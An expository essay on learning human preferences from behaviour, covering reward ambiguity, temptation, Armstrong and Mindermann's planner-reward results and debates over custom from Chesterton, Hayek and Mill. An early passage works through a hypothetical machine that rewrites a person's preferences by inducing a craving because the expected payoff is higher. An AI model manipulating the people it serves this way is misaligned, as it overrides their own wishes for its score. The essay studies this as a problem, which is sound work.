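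Everyone grows up with some restrictions, so it would be wrong to dismiss every preference formed under them. Elster suggests checking whether a preference changes when the options do. If someone prefers the city while living there and the country while living in the country, each preference probably comes from habit. A preference that stays the same after someone has lived in both is more likely to reflect what they learned.

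The problem is more serious when the observer can also change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that even a machine designed to satisfy someone's preferences may have a reason to rewrite them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary help would give Alice 10 points. The machine could instead give her a craving that is very easy to satisfy. It assigns a 1 per cent chance that the craving would count as what she really wants, which would be worth 500 points. Otherwise the result is worth 8. The expected value of rewriting her preferences is 0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 8, or about 12.9 points, so the machine chooses that over ordinary help.

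Armstrong and Mindermann propose calling an action an override when it puts someone in a situation where her own behaviour serves her original preferences badly. This definition covers the craving, but it also counts failing to make her perfectly rational as an override. They acknowledge that it does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity.

### Why behaviour fits many preferences

In all these cases, the observer sees only part of what happened. Even a complete record of behaviour would not settle the matter.

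In the earlier example, Alice walks around her vase every time, even though she loses 1 point for the extra effort. One reward function that explains this subtracts 20 points for a broken vase. Another subtracts nothing for a broken vase but 20 points for the act of kicking one. Both predict the same choices unless the world changes, for example if someone replaces the vase with an unbreakable plastic one. Alice will then walk straight through if she cares about breakages, but she will still go around if she dislikes kicking vases.

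Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, give the general form. If *r* is the true reward, then for any function *h* that assigns numbers to states, the reward

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* × (expected *h* of the next state) − *h*(*s*)

leads to exactly the same behaviour, where *β* here is the weight a person gives to the next period compared with this one. The term with *h* moves reward between an action and its consequences, as in the two explanations of Alice's detour.

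In a world with 10 states and 5 actions in each, a reward function contains 50 numbers. Behaviour supplies only 40, because the probabilities of the five actions in each state must add up to 1, so the observer is short of one number per state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that if two reward functions produce the same behaviour, no method of estimation can tell them apart, because the data look the same under both.

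The remedy is to change the environment and watch what the person does, as when separating care from habit. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to recover the rewards, up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in how actions lead to outcomes. The plastic vase is a small example of such a change. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner's own actions provide this variation by putting the other player in new situations.

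### When the person may be irrational

The remedy works only if the observer knows how the person turns preferences into actions. People often act against their own preferences in systematic ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. That person might carefully keep a cupboard stocked with cigarettes and still be grateful to find it empty.

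They model temptation by dividing the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. Someone who discounts like this takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because 110/2 is 55. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since 110/32 is slightly more than 100/31. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

In their test, a simulated person chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model that allowed only for random slips inferred that she preferred doughnuts. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, because she sometimes passed a doughnut shop on the way there. In a related experiment, 120 people each judged explanations for one of two walks. Those who saw someone set off towards the cafe but end up in the doughnut shop rated giving in to temptation highest. Those who saw someone take a longer route that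 avoided the shop rated avoiding temptation highest. Both groups had already seen the same person go to the cafe twice, which must have made these explanations easier to accept.

So the answer depends on which model of decision-making the observer starts with. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer assumes nothing about it. They describe a person as a pair, (*p*, *R*), in which *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the result, *p*(*R*). At least four pairs fit everything Alice does around the vase:

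| What Alice wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| the vase whole | sensibly, with ordinary human lapses |
| the vase broken | the reverse of the row above, so her choices defeat her aims |
| nothing | by a fixed routine that ignores what she wants |
| to take exactly the steps she takes | by choosing whatever scores best at that moment |

For any reward function, some planner would produce Alice's behaviour. Observing her in new environments doesn't help identify her reward function, because the Alice who defeats her own aims would do so there too. If a plastic vase were in her path, she would walk straight through it, just as the sensible Alice would.

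When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. By this measure, the two bottom rows of the table are among the simplest explanations, because a short program can construct them from a description of her behaviour. The sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions were mistakes, and how large each mistake was. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, and each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, the sensible explanation starts out far less probable than the bottom two. The second row is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses two signs.

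The result about reversed preferences is more secure than the claim that the sensible explanation must be complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann present that claim as a conjecture, and their evidence is that cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what counts as irrational. The result about reversed preferences requires only that flipping two signs takes a short program. It is also more worrying, since a robot that acted on the second row would break the vase.

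Natural selection acts on what animals do, and both Alices do the same things, so an appeal to evolution cannot rule out the Alice who works against her own aims. The two could differ only in how their minds work. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice matches Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have guessed from his confidence that his cards are better. We could tell which if we could see whether her brain was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but we would first have to know which brain activity represents cards, which is itself a hard problem.

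Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that people's preferences are unknowable, since humans judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. To do so, humans must share some starting assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view of what is reasonable to want and do, and observation alone cannot supply that view. This is close to Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

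### Two results from 2026

A person may reveal little about her preferences even as she gets better at serving them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still finding out what she likes. They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss from not making the best choice shrinks towards zero.

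In general, an observer of such a learner can find out only which option is best for her. The proof uses someone who makes the same choice every time. Say Alice has always kept her vase on the hall table, although a shelf and a cupboard were also available. The table might be worth 1 point to her and the others nothing, or all three might be worth a third of a point each. The table is a best choice either way, so no amount of further watching will show which is true. An arrangement that persists unchanged therefore gives the least evidence of how strongly anyone prefers it.

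The observer can infer more if Alice's mistakes follow a regular pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner who gradually settles into choosing each option with a probability proportional to e^*βR*, where *R* is the option's value and *β* now measures how reliably she picks the better one. If Alice eventually keeps the vase on the table 60 per cent of the time, on the shelf 30 per cent and in the cupboard 10 per cent, the observer can calculate that she values the table more than the shelf by ln(0.6/0.3)/*β*, or 0.69/*β*. The average error of such estimates shrinks as the record grows, if she learns fast enough and no option becomes too rare. But the observer has to know *β*, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that the model does not realistically describe human limitations.

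An elementary result shows why observing for longer cannot replace assumptions of this kind. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) considers two possible worlds that produce the same passive record, one collected without asking or changing anything. In the first world, Alice keeps a piano because she loves it. In the second, she doesn't love it but has never dared tell her mother. A robot must decide whether to let the removers take it. If the record leads the robot to say "keep" with probability 0.7, it is right 70 per cent of the time in the first world and at most 30 per cent in the second. Whatever probability it uses, it will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the record is.

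*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by Armstrong, describes the same situation in terms of probability. When two theories make identical predictions, evidence never changes the observer's initial odds between them. These odds don't affect predictions of what Alice will do, but they may be the only thing that matters in deciding what to do on her behalf.

### Assumptions that give an answer

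An observer can get past these limits by assuming something that the record does not contain.

| Assumption | What the observer can then work out | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards depend on a short list of known features | how much each feature matters | the list leaves out something important |
| The observer knows the reward for one action in each state | all the other rewards | a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly |
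| The person is rational apart from random slips | which option she prefers, and often by how much | temptation looks like preference |
| She is equally rational in two sufficiently different environments | the rewards, up to a constant | the same biases may follow her into both |
| She reports her wishes reliably | which of two worlds with identical records is real | she may be mistaken, or afraid to say |

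The first three rows usually also require assuming that the person's beliefs about the world are correct or that the observer knows what they are. Someone may guard an empty safe for years because she thinks it is full. An observer can also assume what people value and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that takes it as obvious that a server wants to win the game, and uses the direction of their serves to estimate what they believe about their chances.

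RLSP relies on several of these assumptions. Shah and colleagues gave it a short list of features and modeled Alice as noisily rational. Shah has said that without good features it would typically learn something useless, such as a reward of 1 for the room exactly as it is and 0 for every other state. That reward fits the evidence as well as any other, and in the household setting it corresponds to the bottom row in the table of Alices.

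The second row deserves particular suspicion because checking the fit won't reveal an error. If a researcher assumes that doing nothing is always worth zero to Bob, but Bob finds idleness miserable, every other estimate will be wrong even though the model still reproduces his behaviour perfectly. The model will fail only when someone uses it to predict what he would do in new circumstances, which is normally why it was built.

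### Does long survival earn respect?

A related argument, much older than inverse reinforcement learning, holds that we should respect customs that have lasted, whether or not anyone can say what they are for. G. K. Chesterton, Friedrich Hayek and Mill respond to it in quite different ways.

Chesterton's fence is the best-known example. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can come back and say what it was for. Chesterton argues that fences do not grow by themselves, so somebody must have had a reason for putting this one there.

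Chesterton's rule allows the reformer to remove the fence once he understands why it is there. The rule also depends on somebody having had a reason, which is nearly certain for a fence but much less so for a pottery motif that spread by random copying or a pension contribution that an employer set by default. Chesterton also did not believe that whatever survives must be best. In *What's Wrong with the World*, he complains that people learn to think "if a thing has been defeated it has been disproved", and says that the opposite is logically true.

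Hayek thought a custom could persist without anyone having a reason for it. In his account, societies tried many rules without understanding them, and groups with rules that worked grew richer and larger or attracted imitators. Surviving traditions may therefore contain knowledge that no individual could state. This is a selected-effect explanation, like the one biologists give for the heart. It doesn't require anyone to prefer the rules that survive, and Hayek thought people often disliked the rules that had made their societies successful.

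Hayek's argument needs evidence that groups with different rules competed, and that the rule in question decided the outcome. Without that evidence, a custom may have survived by drift or lock-in, or because it was good at spreading, as mobile DNA is. A rule can also enlarge a group while making many of its members miserable. Hayek accepted part of this in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), where he remarked that cockroaches have also survived for a long time and denied that traditions selected by group competition are necessarily good.

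In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill is willing to let custom and the feelings that support it decide against him unless he can show that they owe their existence to "other causes than their soundness". He treats a widespread practice as good evidence only if people adopted it, or kept it up, as a means to good ends and on the basis of experience. If societies had tried the rule of women over men, equality, and various mixtures, and had found that the rule of men made both sexes happiest, its general adoption would be some evidence that it had been the best arrangement at the time. Even then, the reasons for it might since have disappeared.

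Mill argued that none of this had happened. No society had tried equality, and the existing system began with physical strength, which law later turned into a right. His condition closely resembles the one that Sterner and colleagues set for conserved functions in biology, where a trait's constancy is evidence of selection only if variants arose. A practice that never had a rival has not been tested, however old it is. This also counts against Hayek's argument, because competition between societies reveals nothing about a rule they all shared.

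Chesterton and Mill also disagree about who has to prove their case. Chesterton puts the burden on whoever wants to remove the fence. Mill thinks the presumption should favour freedom and equal treatment, so anyone who defends a restriction must justify it. He complains that defenders of restrictions never accept this.

The better rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. If the fence might be holding back a bull, and waiting only means a longer walk, the reformer should wait. In England in 1869, a wife's earnings belonged by law to her husband, so waiting until everyone understood the origins of marriage law seriously harmed wives, not the people who advised patience.

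Even a custom that passed all of Mill's tests for preference could be bad for the people who keep it. In 1854, a widow in Hampstead had a bottle of water brought to her every day from a pump in Broad Street, some miles away in Soho, because she liked the taste. Her preference was real by every measure of upkeep, since she went to some trouble and expense, had other water to compare it with, and was not being forced. The water carried cholera, and she died of it that September. The physician John Snow, who recorded her case, learned that the pump was dangerous by comparing where the dead had been drinking, not by asking which water people preferred.
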